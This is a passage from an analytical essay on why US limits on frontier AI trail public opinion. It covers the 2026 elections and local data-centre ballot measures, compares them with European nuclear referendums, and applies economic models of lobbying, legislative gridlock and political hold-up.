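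Bores's defeat was not clearly a verdict on AI safety, though many people saw it as one because AI investors had spent heavily against him. A voter who wanted looser limits had no obvious reason to choose Lasher, who supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said he wouldn't take his cues from the AI companies. The outgoing congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor also backed Lasher. Bores had started far behind. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chances were 10% when the industry's group entered the race and 31% the day before the vote.

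Lasher didn't win a majority either. *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*, in Our Town Downtown, gives him 39.1%, Bores 34%, and Jack Schlossberg 10.8%, with several others behind them. Bores would have won a head-to-head vote if about three in five of the other candidates' supporters had preferred him to Lasher. The result therefore doesn't show that Lasher was the Condorcet winner, and it is even weaker evidence of which limit on frontier AI the district wanted.

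### Did AI decide the midterms?

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several had campaigned against the AI industry. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written state AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won the Senate seat 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, unseated the governor of Texas.

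Some of them would probably have won anyway. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

The number of winners on each side is weak evidence of how voters view limits on AI. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules, won their races. So did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, but many of those were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve called by the next morning, though that count combines two industries. Much of the technology industry's money also went to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made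 Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, so a national swing to the Democrats could have produced a similar result.

In exit polls, two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In Pew's July poll, fewer than 4% named AI as the issue they most wanted to hear about. These results are consistent because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. In November the top issue was still the economy, according to CBS News (2026).

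Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, even though a Republican president was urging communities to accept data centres. Other issues or party loyalty evidently mattered more to these voters.

Some evidence suggests that the issue also affected how people voted. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to vote Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But some people may have chosen a Democrat first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres.

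### Forty votes out of forty-one

Ballot measures avoid this difficulty because they put a single issue to the voters. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and found that voters favoured limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a new review process for certain large developments. Other counts run as high as 47 because they include different measures.

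Only five of the ballot measures were complete bans on data centres, despite headlines about ten states banning them. Another twelve were partial bans, most of them in Ohio, where the usual threshold was 25 megawatts of electricity. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Maine voters chose a 180-day pause.

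Ohio had 21 measures, more than any other state. The table gives unofficial results for ten of them, from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Place | Limit | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Conditions on tax incentives for data centres, and noise rules | 87% |
| Granville | Ban on all data centres | 82% |
| Trenton | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
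| Urbana | Ban above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Hubbard | Ban on all data centres | 76% |
| Piqua | Ban above 25 megawatts | 67% |
| Oregon | Ban above 25 megawatts | 61% |
| Monroe Township | Zoning review of "higher-impact development" | 60% |
| Grove City | Citywide vote on any very large development | 54.6% |
| Sprigg | Zoning review of "higher-impact development" | 53% |

In the national polls on AI, mild limits were more popular than bans. Here, the three measures that only required a review or a further vote did worse than every ban, and a similar one failed in Harwood. This is odd, because someone who wants a ban should normally prefer a review to no limit.

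The likely reason is that these four measures also applied to other kinds of development. A resident who hopes for a new factory or housing estate could lose out from such a review, but would lose little from a rule that only affects data centres. Perry's rule was also mild, but it applied mainly to data-centre companies and won 87%. This fits Alesina and Passarelli's model, in which a limit is most popular when it restricts almost no voters. Four places are too few to be sure, and they may have differed in other ways, such as whether a company had already proposed a site.

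Voters also punished officials. In Piqua, they removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). In Urbana, they recalled the mayor with 73% of the vote.

Local councils had been imposing limits on data centres well before November. Ohio alone already had 125 local moratoria (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). In June, Monterey Park in California voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres (CP&DR, 2026, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*). Three neighbouring cities have adopted temporary moratoria, and a fourth has banned data centres through its zoning code (Governing, 2026).

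### Did people vote as they had told pollsters?

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the data-centre measures rejected development. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a national poll for CNBC in which 63% of voters didn't want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one. Among those who took a side, 83% were against it. The August survey of 1,000 adults found 65% opposed, and another that month found 75%.

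However, the places that voted were not typical. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then on the year's ballots came from citizens' petitions. A petition reaches the ballot only if enough residents care to collect the signatures, often because a company wants to build in their town. In a statewide poll, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on power use. The bans on Ohio's local ballots averaged about 73% support, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Part of that gap must come from undecided people in the poll, and part probably comes from which towns voted.

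Even so, these majorities held up in real campaigns against a well-funded industry. No poll on AI can show whether a majority would do so, not even the Maryland surveys, in which people heard both sides. Voters also had some reason to hesitate, since the Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centres with supporting 69,600 jobs in 2025.

A statewide vote would be a better test, because it would include towns where nobody has proposed a data centre. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. By mid-November it had about 150,000 signatures and probably needed more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

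### Why a data centre is a poor stand-in for a frontier model

People mostly dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI. When respondents to the August survey gave reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

Voters can support AI development but oppose a data centre nearby. In the CNBC poll, supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement preferred continued development of advanced AI to a pause by 55% to 27%, but they opposed a data centre within ten miles of their homes by 40% to 29%. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, similarly found mixed views of AI and overwhelmingly unfavourable views of data centres. The two opinions are still related, since voters in the CBS exit poll who expected AI to help society were more open to having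 a data centre nearby.

A local vote also asks people to give up much less than a national limit would, which can distort the result. Someone in Granville can vote to ban data centres and still use ChatGPT, because the computers will be somewhere else.

Suppose each of 100 towns could host one data centre. Each data centre provides AI services worth 100, spread evenly over all the towns, so the host gets a benefit of 1. The host also receives 10 in taxes but loses 20 from noise and lost water, leaving it 9 worse off. Every town therefore votes no, and nobody has any AI. If every town hosted one, each would gain 100 from the services and 10 in taxes and lose 20, leaving it 90 better off. A national vote to allow data centres everywhere would therefore pass unanimously.

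Local votes can be too lenient as well. A town that gets generous tax payments from a data centre might approve it even though it may raise electricity bills across the whole state. A town's zoning rule can also do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer can train the same model in another town.

The limits have so far had little effect on the industry's growth. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many of the new measures may not stop projects that already have approval, because state laws often protect existing permits.

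The data-centre votes are therefore good evidence that majorities will strictly limit the AI industry when the harms are visible and local. They are a poor guide to how strictly voters would limit frontier training, because voters would then have to weigh a more distant danger against products they use.

### Six votes on nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely in that a few companies run the reactors, many people use the electricity, and a serious accident could harm people far from the plant. Four European countries have held well-known referendums on nuclear power.

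| Vote | What voters decided | For the stricter limit | Against it | Most recent major accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to start up a finished plant at Zwentendorf | 50.5% | 49.5% | None comparable |
| Sweden, March 1980 | How quickly to phase out nuclear power | 38.7% | 58.0% | Three Mile Island, a year earlier |
| Italy, November 1987 | Whether to repeal the state's power to impose sites for plants | 80.6% | 19.4% | Chernobyl, 18 months earlier |
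| Italy, June 2011 | Whether to repeal a law that allowed new plants | 94.1% | 5.9% | Fukushima, three months earlier |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Whether to ban new plants and close old ones after 45 years | 45.8% | 54.2% | Fukushima, over five years earlier |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Whether to accept an energy law that banned new plants | 58.2% | 41.8% | Fukushima, six years earlier |

Austria's vote took place almost five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, so fear of a recent disaster can't explain the result. The margin was fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against the Zwentendorf plant whatever they thought of nuclear power. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never produced any electricity.

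Swedes had three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Line 3 would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. Lines 1 and 2 both allowed the country to finish and use twelve reactors before phasing them out, but Line 2 added public ownership of major power plants and a tax on excess profits from hydroelectricity. Line 2 got 39.1% of the vote, Line 3 got 38.7%, and Line 1 got 18.9%. The other 3.3% of ballots were blank.

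Line 2 would probably have beaten either alternative in a two-way vote, since most Line 1 supporters would presumably have preferred it to Line 3's rapid closure, and most Line 3 supporters would have preferred it to Line 1. Its lead over Line 1 could mean that voters accept a risky industry more readily if the public owns it. It could equally reflect party loyalty, since the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, campaigned for Line 2 and the conservatives for Line 1.

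In 1987, Italians voted to repeal the government's power to choose a nuclear plant site when local authorities failed to agree on one. They also voted, by 79.7% to 20.3%, to repeal payments to municipalities that hosted plants. This kind of referendum can only repeal laws, so voters were not asked directly whether to close the reactors. Governments still took the results as a rejection of nuclear power and had shut the remaining plants by 1990.

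The 94% vote for repeal in Italy's second referendum overstates public agreement. A repeal needs a turnout above 50%, so supporters of nuclear power could do more to defeat it by staying home than by voting. Turnout was about 55%, and roughly half of the electorate voted for repeal. On the same days, Italians voted on a law that helped the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, avoid appearing at his own trials, which probably raised turnout among his opponents.

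In 2016, Swiss voters rejected a Green Party proposal that would have closed three of the country's five nuclear reactors the next year. Six months later, they accepted a law that banned new plants but let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe. The law also subsidised renewable energy, so some people may have supported it for that reason.

### Do majorities restrict nuclear power too much?

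The stricter side won four of the six votes, but the record looks more mixed when other votes are included. Swiss voters narrowly rejected tighter controls on nuclear plants in February 1979 and rejected a ban on new ones in 1984. In 1990, four years after Chernobyl, they approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants with 54.5% of the vote but rejected a complete phase-out. In 2003 only about a third voted for a phase-out, and voters also refused to extend the moratorium. In Taiwan, nearly 60% voted in 2018 to repeal a legal requirement to close every reactor by 2025.

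Voters seem more likely to oppose nuclear power soon after an accident. The two largest majorities against it were both in Italy, within 18 months of Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Swiss support for a phase-out had fallen a long way by 2003. But Italy voted only soon after accidents, so differences between countries could explain part of the pattern.

Voters also seem less willing to impose strict limits when they have more to lose. Austria, which had no working reactor, and Italy, which got less than 5% of its electricity from nuclear power in 1986 and none in 2011, voted for the stricter limit. Sweden, where the share was about a quarter in 1980, and Switzerland, where it was about a third in 2016, voted to keep their reactors running. The voting model predicts this pattern if a voter's type represents everything she would have to give up. Hostility to nuclear power may also have kept the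 share low in the first place.

California doesn't fit this pattern. It got little of its electricity from reactors in 1976, but about two-thirds of its voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have put severe conditions on nuclear plants. The state legislature had passed milder conditions a few days earlier, so Californians who wanted some limit no longer needed the strict one. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll made a similar choice when they preferred standards to a ban by a wide margin.

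These results don't show whether the limits were too strict, because that depends on the harm from an accident and on what replaces the reactors. The best estimate comes from Germany, where parliament, rather than voters in a referendum, decided to close the plants after Fukushima. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha calculated in 2022 that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and the largest part of the cost was early deaths from air pollution. Austria also built a coal-fired power station close to its unused reactor, so its limit may well have been too strict too.

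Even if it was, the theory about concentrated industries doesn't explain why. Air pollution from coal harms the voters themselves, so people who chose coal over nuclear power were probably misjudging the two risks, not ignoring a minority's losses. There was also no small group of private owners to ignore. The state owned Italy's electricity company and most of Austria's industry, Swiss cantons and municipalities owned much of theirs, and the Swedish state was a major owner of reactors. These votes can be evidence of how majorities treat a feared technology with few producers, but they are almost no evidence of how a large owners' share affects the result.

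Referendums on nuclear power suggest that voters will give up a future plant more readily than one that already supplies them. A pause on training new models would be like giving up a future plant, since people could keep the chatbots they already use. But voters don't always get the limit they chose. After Sweden's 1980 referendum, parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor. In 2010 it voted to allow replacements instead, and six of the twelve reactors were still running in the 2020s.

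## Why do laws on frontier AI fall short of what majorities ask for?

Sweden's parliament took thirty years to abandon a limit that voters had chosen. The US Congress hasn't passed any limit on frontier AI, although about two-thirds of Americans want more regulation. Lobbying is the usual explanation, and economists have several theories of how it works. But limits might be looser than voters want even if companies spent nothing on politics.

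### What the law requires

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The nearest thing to a national standard is an accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta reached at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

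The EU has gone further. From August 2026, its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

| What American majorities support | US federal law | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | None (the accord promises outside audits) | Binding duties for models with systemic risk |
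| Compulsory testing before release | None | Developers must test, but need no official approval |
| Power to block a risky system | None written for AI | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Slower development | None | None |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law makes a developer wait for the state's approval before releasing a model.

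The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, created a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat can still have an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

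The companies' main goal in Congress is a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, and so far they have failed to get it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group asked him to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

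The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and its first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a plan to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes.

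### Five firms against 200 million voters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a limit on AI would cost five firms $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 200 million voters. Voters would gain $20 billion and the firms would lose $10 billion, so the limit is worth having. Suppose also that either side can change the chance that the limit becomes law by 10 percentage points by spending $50 million.

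That campaign would be worth $200 million to a single firm, so the firm would pay for all of it even if the other four gave nothing. It would be worth $2 billion in total to the voters and cost them 25 cents each. But one voter's 25 cents changes the law's chances so little that her expected gain is about five millionths of a cent. She does better to keep the money and hope that others pay, which economists call free-riding.

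The number of firms also matters. If 1,000 firms shared the $10 billion loss, the campaign would be worth only $1 million to each, and none would pay for it alone. An industry with few producers is therefore easier to organise, whether or not its firms have market power.

Drawing on Olson, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander advises anyone who wants to predict a policy to look at the weight of the interest groups on each side rather than at opinion polls (*Regulating AI*, 2025). In his account, a group's weight depends on how much money it has, how much the public sympathises with it, how many votes it has among its workers and suppliers, and whether those votes are in places where they count. The AI laboratories have plenty of money but relatively few employees, and most Americans don't trust their leaders.

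### Where the money went in 2026

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, both roughly what they spent in earlier years (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

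*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the same quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of another accounting method.

These sums are small for such companies. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would spend about $6 million a year on lobbying, less than 0.05% of the revenue it expected in 2025. The filings don't show that all the money opposes regulation. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and cybersecurity tests, as well as protection from antitrust law for companies that share information with competitors.

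Much more money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit with the names of donors.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Donors include | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen |
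| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The table shows that some election money supports AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, was therefore wrong about elections when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The table also contradicts the simplest reading of Olson, in which nobody pays to defend the general public.

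But much of the money supporting regulation came from inside the industry. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Voters who want strict limits therefore depend partly on a company those limits would bind, and its idea of a good law may differ from theirs.

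Spending against regulation didn't reliably buy support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. It also spent over $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

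Sledge found that, shortly before the general election, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Campaign-finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Spending figures can understate a group's influence, because a group that threatens candidates only has to spend money when one of them defies it. A group with $20 million can frighten fifty candidates and spend the money against only one. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that party strategists advised Democrats not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million available. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, said that many candidates would find it "easier to say nothing". After the election, he told reporters that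 members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than they feared pro-AI spending.

The totals also leave out personal access. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues note that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with the president. This is the clearest recent case of a limit on the AI industry being loosened after lobbying, and neither campaign advertising nor a large lobbying budget seems to have been the main cause.

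### Can an industry buy the median voter's opinion?

Companies can also try to change what voters want. *Opinion Dynamics with Conflicting Interests* (Mellacher, 2021) models a society of one polluter and 999 other people. They choose a law on a scale from 0, which allows no pollution, to 1, which gives the polluter its maximum profit. The other 999 would be best off at 0, but they don't know this and start with a belief of 0.5.

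In each round of the model, people talk, and each conversation moves the listener's belief part of the way towards the speaker's. The polluter spends all its profits on advertisements that work in the same way. A small share of the others then discover their true interest, as people might after a flood or a heatwave. Finally, everyone votes, and the median belief becomes law. A looser law brings the polluter more profit, which pays for more advertisements, which make the next law looser still.

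If nobody else ever learned the truth, the polluter's view would eventually spread to everyone. If a few people keep learning it and the polluter can't advertise, the law stays close to 0. With advertising, the law stays above 0 under a much wider range of conditions.

A simplified calculation, which tracks the average belief instead of the median and leaves out conversations, shows how sensitive the law is to the share of people who learn the truth. Suppose that at full profit the polluter can reach 500 people per round, that each advertisement closes 2.5% of the gap between a person's belief and 1, and that 0.5% of people learn the truth in each round. Advertising and learning then balance at a law of about 0.6. If 1% of people learn the truth in each round, the law drops to about 0.2. If 1.25% or more do, advertising can't keep the law above 0. Incident reports that help a few more voters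 understand an industry's harms could therefore have a large effect on the law.

In the model, only one side pays for advertisements, and people never become suspicious of the advertiser. Neither assumption fits AI in 2026, when both sides spent heavily and most people distrusted the companies.

More fundamentally, advertising is a poor explanation for the gap between opinion and law. In Mellacher's model, the law always matches what the median voter believes, so successful advertising would make voters want looser limits. But American voters still want stricter limits than they have. If the industry has held back the law, it has mostly done so by influencing politicians.

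### A race between learning and growth

The best time to regulate an industry may be before it has much political power, but that is also when governments know the least about it. Callander describes this as a race. A policymaker who wants the best result for society needs time to learn which rules are right, but the industry gains the power to block them as it grows. Callander assumes that people learn about AI's effects on society mostly by using it, since laboratory tests reveal only some of the harms.

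Under this assumption, it is hard for the government to win the race by slowing the industry down. Suppose the industry's size is 1 today and doubles every year. The government learns the right limit when the industry reaches 16, but the industry can block any law once it reaches 10. It reaches 10 after 3.3 years and 16 after 4, so the government learns too late. If the industry doubled every two years instead, it would reach 10 after 6.6 years and 16 after 8, which is still too late. To win, the government has to learn more from an industry of the same size, for example through compulsory incident reports, or stop the industry from gaining political power as it grows.

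Callander suggests two ways to do the second. Congress could give authority over AI early on to an independent agency, preferably a new one, because companies can otherwise look for the friendliest existing agency. It could also keep the sources of political power in separate firms, so that the companies with the most money aren't the ones with the most jobs and the most popular products. If AI firms compete in politics as well as in the market, they may also tell lawmakers things that a united industry would hide.

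Callander acknowledges that the industry could come to dominate an agency too. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and would be a poor choice politically. He wants the government to license several private bodies to certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan, while AB 1405 from the same year would have required auditors to register with the state. The majorities in the polls want compulsory standards, but Ball's system is voluntary, so a developer that didn't value the legal protection could stay out.

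So far, events fit Callander's race only partly. The AI industry grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, yet it failed to get preemption through Congress and lost several fights in the states. It gained money but lost public sympathy, which Callander also thinks gives an industry political weight. The industry may be further ahead in the part of the race that matters most to it, since no binding federal limit has passed.

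### When companies and professions want strict rules

Lobbying can tighten limits as well as loosen them. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) shows how market power and political power can reinforce each other. The working paper (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) sets out the model, which has two firms and a self-interested politician. The politician can impose a minimum technical standard that only the leading firm can meet. This shuts out the rival, and the leading firm shares the extra profit with the politician.

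The politician wants the leader to be ahead, but not too far ahead. Suppose the leader earns 60 when it competes and 100 when it's alone. Protection from the rival is then worth 40, and if the politician gets a quarter of that, she receives 10. If the leader's technology improves until it would earn 95 against the rival and 105 alone, protection is worth only 10 and she receives 2.5. She then does better to withdraw protection and let the rival catch up. The leader expects this, so it stops investing just before its lead gets that large. The result is a protected monopolist whose technology no longer improves.

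The standard in this model protects nobody from harm, so a strict rule doesn't prove that voters got what they wanted. Callander adds that the first firms in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach and exclude newer ones. Even a company with a safer product may want limits that are too strict. Alesina and Passarelli mention research by Per Fredriksson and Thomas Sterner in which clean firms lobby for higher pollution taxes because they get back more in refunds than they pay.

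Two recent bills on frontier AI would burden the leading developers more than small competitors, so they don't look much like standards that a leader would seek in order to exclude its rivals. Utah's HB 286 placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act exempts developers below its computing threshold. But Ball warns that smaller firms may struggle to comply once the frontier moves past a fixed threshold.

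Professions have their own reasons to want limits. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. Patients may well need that protection, but therapists also gain when a cheap competitor leaves the market. Suppose that each year such a ban is worth $5,000 to each of 100,000 therapists and costs each of 10 million patients $60. The patients lose $600 million in total and the therapists gain $500 million, but only the therapists have much reason to organise, so Olson's argument implies that the limit will be too strict. But professions mostly want to restrict the use of AI in their own field, so this pressure does little to limit the training of frontier models.

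### Could lobbying correct a majority that goes too far?

If a majority would choose too strict a limit, lobbying against it could make society better off. Alesina and Passarelli make this point in reviewing earlier research. A small group of polluters with a lot to lose has no defence in a majority vote, but it can be very effective at lobbying, and this "can improve welfare". Their paper doesn't model lobbying, so this is a remark and not one of its results.

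We can test this with the society of 100 people, where the total benefit of AI is again 200x − 100x² and x runs from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no limit). The table shows how far lobbying could move the limit and still leave society better off than under the majority's choice.

| Owners' share of the benefit | Total harm | Majority's choice | Social optimum | Lobbying helps if the final level is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
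| 0 | 80x | 0.6 | 0.6 | Never |
| 20% | 80x | 0.5 | 0.6 | Between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 50% | 80x | 0.2 | 0.6 | Between 0.2 and 1 |
| 60% | 80x | 0 | 0.6 | Anywhere above 0 |
| 50% | 120x | 0 | 0.4 | Between 0 and 0.8 |

Moderate lobbying helps society whenever owners take a share of the benefit. But the owners have no reason to stop at the optimum, because they want almost no limit. If they removed the limit entirely, society would be better off than under the majority's choice only if the owners took 60% of the benefit.

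Gary Becker, another economist, argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups limits bad policies, because people who lose more from a policy lobby harder against it. This competition works only if the losers can organise. The people whom a frontier model might harm include foreigners, children and companies that don't yet know they are at risk, and none of them lobbies in proportion to what they could lose.

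The argument also applies less well to AI in 2026 than it might seem. Majorities preferred safety standards to a ban, so the owners weren't facing the extreme majority that would most justify their lobbying. The United States also has no binding federal limit, which puts it near the top of the scale. Lobbying could be a useful correction if it led to moderate standards when voters wanted very strict ones. But if lobbying is the reason there are no federal standards at all, it has probably gone too far, unless the harm from frontier AI is small.

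### Limits can fail without any lobbying

Politicians may have been able to ignore the majority because voters gave AI low priority, but in the November exit polls more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their choice. If low priority among voters held Congress back, its members should now be more willing to pass limits. Trahan published her tougher plan for the FRONTIER Act about two weeks after the election, which fits this explanation. But her party, the Democrats, had just won control of both houses, so she may simply have needed to make fewer concessions to Republicans.

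Laws also take time. Many of the events that worried the public, including the Hugging Face break-in, happened in the second half of 2026, and even a willing legislature could hardly have passed a complicated law by December.

The rules for passing federal laws also make limits looser. Suppose the present law is at 9 on the scale from 0 (a ban) to 10 (no limit), and the median senator wants 4. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the senator who would cast the 60th wants 7. She will vote for a new limit only if it's closer to 7 than the present law is, so nothing stricter than 5 can pass. If the president wants 8, he will veto anything stricter than 7, so even without lobbying, the new limit will be at least three points looser than the median senator wants.

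The new Senate will have 56 members on the Democratic side, so a bill with all their votes will still need four Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, based on the seat counts in Lau and colleagues. Some incoming House committee leaders have also lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

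These obstacles help any group that wants to block a bill, because it needs to win over only one house or the president. They sometimes hurt the industry too. The White House and technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws, but the same obstacles make such a bill hard to pass.

Utah's HB 286 failed even though Republicans control the legislature and a bill needs only a simple majority, so deadlock like that in Congress wasn't the reason. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later its sponsor, the Republican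 Doug Fiefia, unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, so the fight evidently did him little harm with his party's voters. He plans to bring the bill back.

In this case a limit failed because the Trump administration opposed it. Companies may have helped shape the administration's view, but Trump could also have reached it on his own, since his administration stresses American leadership in AI in its proposals.

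Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to oppose limits even if they share voters' fears. If a strict American limit only moved the most advanced work to China, Americans would lose the benefits and still face some of the danger. The H200 decision makes it doubtful that concern about China drives the administration's whole policy, because selling advanced chips to Chinese companies helps them compete. Supporters of such sales reply that they keep China dependent on American technology. Concern about China also doesn't explain the lack of milder rules, since developers could publish a safety plan and report accidents with hardly any delay to their work.

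## Can AI firms make voters unwilling to regulate them?

*Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) describes how a firm can escape regulation by designing its product so that regulating it would hurt the firm's own customers. If enough voters are customers, the majority then chooses not to regulate the product. The firm doesn't need to lobby politicians or use advertising to change what voters believe.

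They call this the political hold-up problem. In economics, a hold-up can arise when one side makes an investment it can't undo and the other side can still change the terms. Here, the firm invests and voters can always change the law afterward. The firm protects itself by choosing an investment that changes which law voters want.

### Early laws and late votes

In the model, a firm is about to develop a new product. Production harms everybody equally, whether or not they buy the product, unless a regulation bans the harm. The regulation also makes production more expensive. Events happen in four stages:

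1. Voters decide by simple majority whether to regulate in advance.
2. The firm picks a technology that it can't change later and pays for the research, or develops nothing.
3. Voters see the technology and vote again. They can keep an early regulation, repeal it or introduce a new one.
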